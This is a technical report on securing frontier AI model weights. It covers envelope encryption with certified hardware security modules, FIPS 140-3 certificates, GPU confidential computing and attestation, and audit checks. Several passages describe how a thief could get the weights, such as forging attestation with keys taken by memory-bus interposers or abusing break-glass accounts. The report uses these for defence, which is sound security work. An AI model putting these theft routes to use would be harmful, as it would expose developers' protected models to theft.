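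Encrypting memory at full speed would take about 105 AES circuits per H100, so this design would have to wait for a new chip. The certificate would be much more useful to a developer, because erasing the key would make the weights in memory unreadable, and the laboratory already tests key erasure. An attacker could still steal the weights over the network, because the GPUs would decrypt them for any program that had permission to use them.

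## What certified hardware security modules can protect

A certified hardware security module (HSM) can protect the keys that decrypt a frontier model's weights, though it is far too small and slow to run the model. Developers can already buy or rent certified HSMs, whereas a GPU that encrypts its own memory would require a new chip.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises organisations to encrypt model weights at rest and store the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) "for later on-demand decryption". The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organisations that run someone else's model, though the same reasoning applies to a developer storing its own. The document doesn't say that the HSM needs a FIPS certificate.

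Later NSA guidance also recommends encrypting data during computation, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), but an HSM can't do this for model weights.

### Envelope encryption step by step

Envelope encryption means encrypting data with one key and then encrypting that key with another:

ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, weights)

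wrapped key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

The master key stays in the HSM. Engineers describe a key in encrypted form as "wrapped".

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers this through its Key Management Service (KMS), which keeps customers' master keys in AWS's own HSMs. AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, a page of its documentation, describes the procedure. To encrypt part of a model:

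1. The developer's server asks KMS for a new data key.
2. An HSM generates a random key and returns it in two forms, plaintext and wrapped.
3. The server encrypts the weights with the plaintext key, then erases that key from its memory.
4. The server stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights.

To load the model later:

1. The server sends the wrapped key to KMS, but not the weights.
2. KMS checks that the server has permission to use the master key.
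3. An HSM unwraps the data key and returns it.
4. The server's ordinary processor decrypts the weights and erases the data key.

Storing the wrapped key next to the weights is safe, since nobody can unwrap it without the HSM.

AWS decrypts a master key only inside an HSM, and only for the few milliseconds needed to use it. Otherwise, the key is stored encrypted. According to AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), which covers a version of the HSM behind KMS, keys derived from a "domain key" encrypt each customer's master key, and the HSM derives another key from the master key to wrap the data key.

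A developer can also import a master key that it generated elsewhere. NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024), which validated the same HSM at Level 3, gives no assurance about the security of imported keys. The HSM can't make a key secure if the developer generated it badly or left a copy on a laptop.

### When the data key leaves

The HSM's cryptographic boundary is its metal case. The security policy lists customers' data keys among the sensitive security parameters, but describes their use as "Used outside of the module". The certificate covers how the HSM generates, wraps and exports a data key, but not what the developer's server does with the exported key.

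Before the data key leaves the HSM, the HSM encrypts it with a temporary key shared with one of AWS's KMS servers. TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, then protects it on the way to the developer. The developer's server holds the key in memory as plaintext, where its safety depends on the operating system, the access controls and how quickly the software erases it. AWS's *Generate data keys* says that KMS doesn't store, manage or track data keys. The developer can have KMS release a key only to a machine that proves what software it is running, which limits where the key can go.

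The plaintext key needs to exist only during decryption, which takes 0.2 seconds for a 1 GB file at an assumed rate of 5 GB per second. The plaintext weights stay in memory, so an intruder on the server who missed the key could still take them.

### 32 kilobytes of keys for a terabyte of weights

Suppose a developer cuts a 1 TB model into 1,000 pieces, or shards, of 1 GB each, and gives each shard its own 32-byte key. The keys come to

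1,000 × 32 bytes = 32 KB

so 32 KB of keys pass through the HSM, while 1 TB of weights, about 31 million times as much, does not. Wrapping adds some overhead. In AWS's sample response, a wrapped 32-byte key takes up 167 bytes, which would make 167 KB for the whole model.

The developer has to split the model anyway, because AES-GCM, the encryption method that KMS uses, can encrypt at most 68.72 GB in one operation. A 1 TB model therefore needs at least 15 pieces, based on the limit given on AWS's security blog. Using more pieces lets the developer give each server only the keys for its part of the model.

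The HSM could encrypt and decrypt the weights itself, but AWS's *encrypt* limits each request to 4,096 bytes, so encrypting 1 TB would take about 244 million requests. The table compares this with fetching 1,000 data keys, using the default limits in AWS's *Request quotas* and ignoring network delays.

| Where the master key is | Requests per second | Time for 1,000 data keys | Time for 1 TB of weights |
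|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's own HSM cluster, connected to KMS | 1,800 | 0.6 seconds | 38 hours |
| KMS in most regions | 10,000 | 0.1 seconds | 6.8 hours |
| KMS in six regions, including Frankfurt | 20,000 | 0.05 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| KMS in three regions, including Ireland | 100,000 | 0.01 seconds | 41 minutes |

AWS can raise all of these limits except the first. But sending the weights through the HSM would gain the developer very little, because they would still have to leave it as plaintext to run on GPUs.

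Envelope encryption also scales to larger workloads. If 100 copies of the model restarted together, they would need 100,000 data keys, which KMS could supply in 10 seconds at the most common rate limit. At the same shard size, the 12 TB training checkpoint from the earlier example would need 12,000 keys, totaling 384 KB of key material.

Replacing the master key also takes little computation, because the developer only has to rewrap the 1,000 data keys. An HSM can do this without releasing any of them in plaintext. If a thief already has the data keys, though, rewrapping them won't protect the weights. The developer would have to re-encrypt the weights with new data keys, and the thief could still read any old ciphertext they had copied.

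The small size of the keys also helps a thief. Someone who already has the encrypted weights, perhaps from an old backup, needs only the 32 KB of keys to decrypt them, and network monitoring could easily miss a transfer that small.

### Other keys to keep in a certified module

A developer has many keys besides those for its weights. Entrust lists code signing, identity management and secure web connections among the uses of its nShield 5s. Slides from AWS (2022) show that KMS wraps keys for disk volumes, databases and model files.

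| Key | What it protects | Does a key have to leave the HSM? |
|---|---|---|
| Code-signing and firmware keys | The software and firmware on servers and GPUs, by preventing an attacker from passing off an altered version as genuine | No, the HSM makes each signature |
| Identity and access keys | The certificates and login tokens with which staff and servers prove who they are | No, if the key only makes signatures |
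| Disk-encryption keys | Everything on a lost, stolen or discarded drive | Yes, the drive or server needs the key while it is running |
| Link-encryption keys | Weights and other data crossing a network | The long-term identity key can stay, but the machines at each end need temporary keys for the traffic |

HSMs suit signing keys particularly well because the whole signing calculation takes place inside the device. An attacker who breaks into the developer's build server can't copy the key. They may be able to make the HSM sign malicious code while they have access, but they lose that ability once the developer removes them. If they had a copy of the key, they could keep signing code on their own computer.

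Identity keys need as much care as the master key for the weights. KMS releases data keys to any server or person with the right permission, so a thief who can impersonate an authorised server doesn't need to attack the HSM.

### Requiring more than one person

The NSA and its partners recommend giving only a small group of privileged users access to weights, with two-person control. HSMs can help enforce this. In AWS's CloudHSM, which gives customers their own HSMs, an administrator can require several people to approve signing with a particular key, sharing it, or using it to wrap or unwrap other keys.

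Thales' *Quorum Policies*, from a company that makes HSMs, describes the purpose as preventing one person from acting alone. An attacker has to recruit an accomplice or steal several sets of credentials. Suppose any two of three people can approve a request, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing their credentials to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two sets is

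3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. The thefts may well not be independent. If all three people log in through the same system, a break-in there could expose them all.

Approval also takes time. An inference service may need to restart servers at three in the morning, and few developers would want to wake two people each time. A more practical rule lets approved servers get their keys automatically and requires two people for rarer steps, such as adding a server to the approved list or letting a researcher's machine decrypt the weights. This rule doesn't protect against an intruder on a server already on the list.

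### What the logs record

According to Encryption Consulting, AWS's logging service records each use of a KMS key, including who made the request, which key they used, the time and the network address. The developer can also attach a label to each shard. KMS requires the same label at decryption and may include it in the log in plaintext, so "shard 417" would be a better label than the codename of an unreleased model.

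These logs can reveal unusual behaviour. A server that normally requests 500 keys when it starts might request all 1,000, or an employee might request keys at the weekend from an unfamiliar address. But the logs record only key releases, so if an intruder copies weights that are already in memory, KMS receives no request and logs nothing.

Attackers may also try to delete evidence of what they did. AWS's HSM has a command that lets authorised users delete its internal audit logs, so it is important to keep copies of the logs elsewhere. The agencies recommend backup storage in which nobody can alter log data.

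### Revocation by destroying keys

A developer can make every encrypted copy of a model unreadable, including backups it has lost track of, by destroying the master key needed to unwrap the data keys. It also has to delete any copies of the master key in other regions. AWS's *Delete an Amazon KMS key* warns that deletion is irreversible. Disabling the key is a safer first step during an incident, because the developer can enable it again.

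Revocation fails once a thief has a plaintext copy of the weights. It also fails if the thief has the ciphertext and plaintext data keys, because decrypting with them doesn't involve KMS. After the developer deletes the master key, its own servers can likewise keep running a model they have already loaded until they next restart.

The agencies advise organisations to plan to irretrievably delete models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them. For weights, this means finding and erasing the plaintext copies as well as the keys. Erasing the keys is much easier, provided the developer knows where all the copies are.

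### Seven thefts

The table shows how much a certified HSM helps against each type of theft, assuming the developer encrypts its stored weights as described above.

| Theft | Effect of the HSM |
|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Stops it |
| Stolen backup | Stops it |
| Intercepted link | Stops it only where the weights cross the link in encrypted form |
| Stolen HSM | Stops or slows it, depending on the device |
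| Compromised inference server | Doesn't affect theft of loaded weights |
| Insider with valid access | Slows it if the developer requires a second person's approval |
| Flaw in the serving code | Doesn't affect it |

Someone who steals a disk gets encrypted shards and wrapped keys. Guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible, so the thief can't recover the weights unless the disk also holds plaintext, which could be in a temporary file or in a copy of memory that the server saved when it crashed.

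The same encryption protects backups if they are stolen. The agencies recommend keeping an encrypted copy of each release and storing the keys separately in an HSM or secure vault. However, a thief can keep a stolen backup for decades and wait for someone to leak the key or find a weakness in the encryption.

If the server reads encrypted shards from network storage, someone who intercepts the traffic gets only ciphertext. The HSM can also hold the keys that the machines use to identify each other. It does not protect weights on a link that carries plaintext, such as the PCIe connection in an ordinary GPU server.

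AWS's HSM holds its keys only in volatile memory, so it loses them when a thief unplugs it. The nShield 5s keeps some root secrets in plaintext even without power, protected by hard epoxy, so a well-equipped thief could try to extract them. In either case, the thief also needs the encrypted weights. If the stolen HSM held the only copy of the master key, the developer can no longer decrypt its own model. AWS avoids this by sharing domain keys among a group of HSMs.

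An inference server needs permission to get data keys from the HSM, so an intruder who controls the server can get them too, because the HSM can't distinguish the intruder's requests from legitimate ones. Usually the intruder won't need to request keys, because the weights are already in memory. If the developer splits the model between two servers and gives each only half of the keys, the intruder has to break into both, which slows the theft. The HSM helps enforce that split, but the developer has to set the permissions.

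**Insider with valid access.** An employee can't copy the master key out of the module, so they have to request data keys through the service. This leaves a record and lets the developer require a second person's approval. If the employee's job involves working with plaintext weights, they can copy those without requesting any more keys.

Suppose a bug in the serving code lets a customer send a request that returns part of the server's memory. The customer could extract weights without a password or key, and the HSM wouldn't stop this because its role ended when the model loaded. The same bug might also expose a data key that the software had failed to erase, which would make an old stolen backup partly readable.

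### Correct algorithms can still be weak

Even against a stolen disk, the protection depends on the strength of the cryptography. Validation tests whether a module implements approved algorithms correctly. NIST runs the algorithm tests as a separate programme, which issued certificate A1908 for the main cryptographic library in AWS's HSM. An AES implementation passes by producing the output the standard specifies for every input tested, which doesn't rule out someone finding a better way to attack AES itself.

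Security policies state a strength for each algorithm. AWS gives 112 to 192 bits for the signatures that authenticate commands to its HSM. A strength of 112 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps. If someone finds a faster attack, the strength falls, even though the module and its certificate stay the same.

AI systems are now finding such attacks. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and a new attack on a version of AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result affected systems in use.

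A more serious announcement followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they were there from the start. A laboratory could therefore have tested a module that used the affected algorithms and correctly found no errors in its implementation.

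The companies didn't name any algorithms and don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They support a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the findings don't affect. Those standards replace public-key algorithms, which are used for signatures and for agreeing on keys over a network. The companies' support for the move suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key algorithms rather than in AES, though the companies haven't confirmed this.

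If so, a stolen disk of AES-encrypted weights would still be safe, but other parts of the envelope scheme might not be. KMS uses public-key cryptography to authenticate commands to its HSMs, agree on temporary keys and set up TLS connections. An attacker who could break it might forge an authorised command, or record a connection and recover the data keys that crossed it. Forging a command would also require access to AWS's internal network, because the HSMs accept traffic only from known machines on that network.

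Some certified HSMs already support post-quantum algorithms. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, reports that the Thales Luna T7 (certificate 5450) was the first with a FIPS 140-3 validation covering the NSA's full set. AWS's certificate 4884 lists no post-quantum algorithms. It had a sunset date of 17 November 2026, so customers should check which certificate covers their current HSMs. A newer version of the module was under test in May, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026).

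AWS offers TLS that combines classical and post-quantum key exchange in all regions outside China, except on the FIPS endpoints in GovCloud, its cloud for the US government. GovCloud customers who require a FIPS endpoint therefore can't use the stronger key exchange.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A developer on a similar schedule should check the algorithms listed on an HSM's certificate as well as its security level, since a Level 3 module may support only the older public-key algorithms.

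## Releasing weight keys only to attested GPUs

A developer can make stolen server credentials less useful by having the key service check the requesting machine as well as its permissions before releasing a data key. The machine has to send an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that identifies the machine and the software it is running. Confidential computing then stops the machine's operator from reading the memory that holds the key and the decrypted weights.

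### From power-on to plaintext weights

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence for a model running on someone else's servers, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain what happens inside the GPU. The CPU must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, both of which isolate a whole virtual machine from the computer hosting it.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software image that will run the model, and gives the key service a policy listing the hardware and software it accepts.
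2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It has an identity key that NVIDIA fused into the chip, and it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The operator launches an isolated virtual machine from the developer's image. The hardware takes measurements, which are hashes of the software.
4. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key for encrypting the data they exchange.
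5. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The virtual machine returns signed evidence from the CPU and GPU, tied to that nonce.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values for approved firmware and software.
7. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU, encrypting them again for the journey.

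The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an earlier valid response. NVIDIA also has the verifier reject unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and disabled security features. A GPU in developer mode, which leaves performance counters readable, fails the check too.

Suppose an administrator alters the serving program so that it saves the decrypted weights to disk. The program's hash changes, the evidence no longer matches the policy, and the key service withholds the key. But if the developer's approved program already has a bug that leaks memory, its hash matches and the key service releases the key, because the measurements identify the code but don't show whether it is safe.

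The verifier and the key service can be separate products. In one of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a program from the security company Fortanix handles attestation and policy, and a second Fortanix program manages and releases the keys. An HSM can still hold the master key, as it does in ordinary envelope encryption.

### What NVIDIA's protected modes cover

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM for encrypted transfers to and from the CPU. Each message has a new initialisation vector, so the same data sent twice produces different ciphertext. Both ends count the messages, so a replayed one fails to decrypt. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and, outside developer mode, its performance counters, which could reveal information about the workload.

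The white paper is less clear about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft while they serve users, however, describes weights on Hopper and Blackwell as plaintext in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, where access controls determine which code may read them. It says the memory is unencrypted because encryption would slow it down too much.

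NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes fit that account. They list encryption between the GPU and external memory for one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, and not for the H100 or B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). So a developer should assume that weights are plaintext in the memory of the GPUs that run frontier models, unless NVIDIA documents memory encryption for a particular chip.

The protected modes also limit how large a model can be. The table uses the memory sizes from the earlier examples.

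| Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | Total GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 80 GB | None |
| Eight H100s | 8 | 640 GB | Plaintext |
| One B200 | 1 | 180 GB | None |
| Several B200s | Up to 8 | 1,440 GB | Encrypted |

A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits only in the last of these. The white paper described that mode in August 2025, but according to the release notes from the same month, the software temporarily allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. The software has since added support for the mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with several GPUs and encrypted links between them.

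NVIDIA also reported in the release notes that the eight-GPU Hopper mode could not replace its encryption keys while running, so the operator had to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one to change them. NVIDIA warned that a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext in the meantime and try to break the key.

All of these modes rely on the CPU. In the sequence above, the weights are plaintext in the virtual machine's memory before they reach the GPU, and software on the CPU checks the GPU's attestation. Someone who defeats the CPU's isolation can therefore take the weights without attacking the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues list this dependence among the gaps between Blackwell and their SL5 draft. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer does not have to trust the CPU.

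They also warn about composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several individually approved operations to get data out. Checking each piece of code separately would miss such an attack. As one remedy, they suggest running only larger, merged routines that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination, though this may make the software harder to build.

Outside researchers have had trouble checking NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes this to a proprietary system and a shortage of detailed specifications. A later study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how the parts fit together before examining their security.

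### Newer racks and other companies' chips

NVIDIA's latest rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing now covers the full rack. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, that includes all the NVLink connections, and data is encrypted in transit on every bus. A very large model could then run without its weights crossing a link in plaintext. A buyer would still want to know whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory.

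Google and Amazon were behind NVIDIA in confidential computing for AI chips in early 2026. At an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative confirmed that the company's AI accelerators, called TPUs, didn't yet support it, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google's seventh-generation TPU does have a built-in root of trust and checks its firmware at start-up. Amazon can attest the software on a server before it decrypts weights for its Trainium and Inferentia chips, but elsiejang1 found no public evidence that those chips encrypt their memory.

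This matters to developers that use several kinds of chip, such as Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. If the same weights run on all of them, a thief can target the least protected. The developer could keep its most sensitive model on NVIDIA hardware, but it would lose some flexibility and might pay more.

### Anthropic's confidential inference design

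The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in 2025 assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected environment (the "enclave"). It involves three parties that don't trust one another. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, users want to keep their prompts and answers secret, and the cloud provider wants to host the service without being able to read either.

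The same mechanism can protect both model weights and user prompts. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation. The model owner's key service checks the attestation and encrypts the weights' data key with that public key, so only the enclave can decrypt it. A user's software can do the same with a prompt. Since the plaintext of both exists only inside the enclave, a cloud provider employee who copies the server's network traffic can't read the model or the conversation.

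The scheme depends on the enclave's program not leaking what it decrypts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code. The code is easier to share because the program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source and checks that the result is identical to everyone else's. Otherwise, whoever compiled the program could have added a function that copies the weights.

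The location of the key service involves a trade-off:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | Someone who takes over the administrator's account can edit the policy and release the key to themselves |
| A machine the model owner controls | The cloud account can't change the policy | The owner has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly |
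| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected environment | Hard to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding the last option, since RAND wants the enclave to generate the key and be the only place that stores it. RAND also wants the enclave to run only audited, signed code and to resist physical attacks.

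This conflicts with FIPS 140-3 because moving the key into the enclave takes it out of the certified HSM. The enclave could use a certified software library, but such libraries are usually certified only at Level 1, and the certificate doesn't cover physical protection. A developer that followed RAND's advice might be better protected against a malicious cloud administrator but have a weaker certificate to show customers.

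When a developer fixes a serious flaw in the enclave's program, the developer also has to remove the old version's hash from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can launch the old version, pass attestation, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when the enclave needs to load weights, which leaves an attacker fewer chances to request a key.

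### Which parts a FIPS 140-3 certificate can cover

| Part of the chain | Can a certificate cover it? |
|---|---|
| The HSM that holds the master key | Yes |
| Cryptographic libraries in the key service and the virtual machine | Yes, as software modules |
| A security processor or encryption block in the CPU or GPU | Yes, if the vendor has it validated |
| The list of approved measurements and the rules for releasing keys | No |
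| The serving code that handles the plaintext weights | No |
| The isolation of the virtual machine and GPU as a whole | No |

The certificates in the upper half of the table could be useful. A laboratory can check that a security block protects its signing key and produces correct signatures, and attestation would be worthless without both. NIST has validated the H100 and a security module in NVIDIA's Vera CPU, so a laboratory has tested at least some of the hardware in this chain.

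The key-release policy can still be wrong when every signature is valid. If a developer mistakenly approved a debug-mode enclave, the hardware would sign an accurate report, the key service would match it to the policy, and the HSM would unwrap the key. An attacker could then read the weights with ordinary debugging tools, even though every certified module had worked as its certificate describes.

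Isolation is hard to certify for a different reason. It depends on the CPU's memory controls, the GPU's firmware and access rules, NVIDIA's driver, and how the operator has configured them. Several companies make these parts, and much of what the parts do isn't cryptography. NIST instead addresses isolation in guidance, which developers can follow but which doesn't lead to a certificate. According to elsiejang1, NIST's earlier reports on hardware-enabled security covered confidential computing on CPUs but not on accelerators. In 2026, NIST drafted a report on using confidential computing and key management to protect data in AI workloads.

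### Attacks through the memory bus

In 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the CPU protections that this chain relies on: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the usual term for a protected environment.) All three use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use.

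*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that had the latest updates and a fully trusted status. It also reports recovering signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The equipment used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit a weakness in how the CPUs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can learn from the repetition without breaking AES. Nertney and Mandakolathur call this property "unacceptable" for traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which is why NVIDIA changes the initialisation vector for each message. Intel's earlier protection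 for personal computers also avoided repetition, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel dropped that defence from its server chips to support 1 TB.

A certificate would probably not have revealed the problem. An encryption block can pass NIST's algorithm tests by always producing the same correct ciphertext for a given input, and that repetition helps the attacker.

For weight keys, the effect on attestation is more serious than the leak from a single machine, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that describes an ordinary computer as a protected one. Chuang and colleagues did this with real applications, including a front end for a language model. They didn't have to break the GPU to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload unprotected, because they presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer.

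To steal weights this way, an attacker would obtain the encrypted weights and a stolen attestation key, then send the key service a forged report. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor with current firmware, the report passes. The HSM then unwraps the data key, and the key service sends it to a computer that the attacker fully controls. A separate check on the requester's identity would still be an obstacle, so developers should keep one.

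*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, using software alone, without physical access. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. Someone with the secret could forge reports showing newer, safer firmware than the chip is running, so a policy that only requires the latest update wouldn't help. Developers would do better to leave such processors off the approved list.

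### How the vendors replied

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw it had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel may be unable to fix existing chips anyway, since it indicated to the researchers that it couldn't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale.

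AMD sometimes releases updates for attacks outside its threat model, though a developer can't count on a fix. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, researchers with physical access found a way to run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD called the attack out of scope but released updates in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper sets a goal of stopping leaks through interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, which it classes as basic physical attacks. It excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. TEE.fail used a cheap interposer on DDR memory, but NVIDIA leaves the encryption of that memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude the attack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a page for companies deploying models this way, more plainly lists physical attack among the things the system doesn't protect against.

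Users of confidential computing have responded by checking where the hardware is. Some services now verify that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, and others accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places. A frontier developer could keep such a list fairly easily, since running 100 copies of a model on 100 servers with two CPUs each would mean listing 200 processors. An attacker could then no longer buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to request the weights. They would have to get an interposer into one of those 100 servers, past the data centre's guards and cameras.

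### The attacker that Levels 3 and 4 assume

Intel and AMD assume an attacker who may control all the software on the host but can't touch the hardware. In this respect, their designs resemble a FIPS 140-3 Level 1 module, which relies on its surroundings for physical security. Levels 3 and 4 are designed for an attacker who has the device and is trying to open or probe it.

That is a reasonable assumption when a developer rents servers from a large cloud company with good physical security and no wish to steal from its customers, but much less so when the suspected thief owns the building. NVIDIA presents theft by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for companies that supply models, and offers confidential computing as the answer. Dell and SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' own premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A customer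 may have no way to read the weights through software, but could have months alone with the server. A laboratory would at least have tested how well a Level 3 HSM in the same room resists being opened.

A tamper-responding enclosure around the server could make up for part of this. An attacker would have to open the case to fit an interposer, and the enclosure would then erase the keys it held. However, the secrets a CPU uses for attestation are fused into the chip and would survive. The attacker could fit the interposer, restart the server, pass attestation again and receive another copy of the weight key.

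The designer could prevent this by storing a second credential in the enclosure's erasable memory and having the key service require both the credential and the attestation. Opening the case would destroy the credential, and the server would get no more weight keys until the developer had inspected the server and issued a new credential. The second credential would be a critical security parameter (CSP), so a laboratory could test its erasure under FIPS 140-3.

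## What a FIPS 140-3 certificate proves in an audit of weight security

An auditor assessing how well a developer protects its weights often starts with the developer's description of its encryption. The statements below sound similar, but each needs different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "We use FIPS-validated encryption" | An active certificate, and proof that the developer's software uses that module | The module is a Level 1 library that encrypts customers' prompts and never handles the weights |
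| "Our weight keys are held in Level 3 HSMs" | An active Level 3 certificate, and proof that those HSMs hold the keys to the weights | Hundreds of servers can get data keys and have plaintext weights in memory |
| "Our weights are protected to FIPS 140-3 Level 3" | A Level 3 certificate for a module that encloses the plaintext weights everywhere they exist | The module erases its keys when someone opens it but leaves the weights |

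The claim about weights doesn't follow from the claim about keys. Suppose a developer generates its master key in a Level 3 HSM and never exports it, but a researcher has a decrypted copy of the model on a laptop. The claim about keys is true, and a thief can still get the weights by stealing the laptop.

Even without that laptop, the GPUs running the model hold the weights in plaintext outside the HSM, and the H100's own certificate is only for Level 2.

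A developer could accurately make a narrower claim: "We encrypt stored weights with AES-256, keep the master keys in HSMs validated at Level 3, and decrypt the weights on servers outside those HSMs." An auditor can check each part of this claim. The auditor should also ask which scale any level refers to, because a developer that claims "level 3" security might mean RAND's SL3 rather than FIPS 140-3 Level 3. RAND describes its SLs as benchmarks and not a compliance regime, so no certificate supports an SL3 claim.

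### The auditor's checks, in order

The checks start with public records and move on to the developer's own systems, which take much longer to inspect.

| Check | What the certificate and security policy show | What the auditor has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate number and active status | Everything needed | Nothing |
| 2. Exact version deployed | The validated versions | The version on each device |
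| 3. Level in each area | Everything needed | Nothing |
| 4. Approved mode of operation | How to configure it | Whether the developer did so |
| 5. Whether the weight keys are in that module | Nothing | The path from an encrypted file to its master key |
| 6. Who can request decryption | The module's own roles | Permissions, key-release policies and emergency accounts |
| 7. Where plaintext exists afterwards | Nothing | Servers, GPUs, checkpoints, backups and laptops |

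**Certificate number and status.** A developer that can't give a certificate number may have bought a product that its vendor calls "FIPS compliant", which may mean only that the vendor believes the product would pass validation. A certificate can also expire, as AWS's certificate 4884 did when it passed its sunset date in November. An expired certificate is weaker evidence that a device is secure, though it doesn't show that the device has become insecure.

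**Version.** The auditor compares the hardware and firmware versions on the certificate with those on the devices. This is easy for a few HSMs and harder for the software library that decrypts the weights, which may run on thousands of servers. If 5 per cent of servers had an unvalidated version and the auditor checked 20 at random, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent. It is better to query every server automatically. A mismatch may have a good explanation, such as an urgent security fix that NIST hasn't validated yet, and the auditor should record the reason.

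The auditor should list every module that handles the weight keys, since a Level 3 HSM may pass them to a Level 1 library. FIPS 140-3 has no rule for combining the Levels of several modules into a rating for a whole system, so a developer can't use the HSM's Level to describe everything between the HSM and the GPU.

A validated module can still offer non-approved services. Its security policy explains how to set it up in approved mode, and the auditor can compare those instructions with the module's actual configuration. The auditor should look in particular at the operation that unwraps the weights' data keys, since a developer could use approved cryptography for its website but not for its models.

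**Location of the weight keys.** An auditor can trace a key like this:

1. Choose an encrypted piece of the model at random from production storage.
2. Find the identifier of the master key that wrapped its data key.
3. Locate that master key in an HSM, and match the HSM to the certificate.
4. Check whether the HSM generated the key or the developer imported it, because an imported key may have copies elsewhere.
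5. At an agreed time, disable the master key and try to load the model on a newly started server.

If the model loads anyway, the server has access to another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. The auditor needs to use a server with no keys or weights in memory, because servers already running the model should keep running it.

The auditor should find out who can request decryption, beyond the ordinary users. Experts told RAND that some companies give a few people in operations, legal or compliance roles "break glass" access, which can include all the relevant encryption keys. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts can bypass the usual controls. The auditor should also find out who can edit the key-release policy, since those people can grant themselves access.

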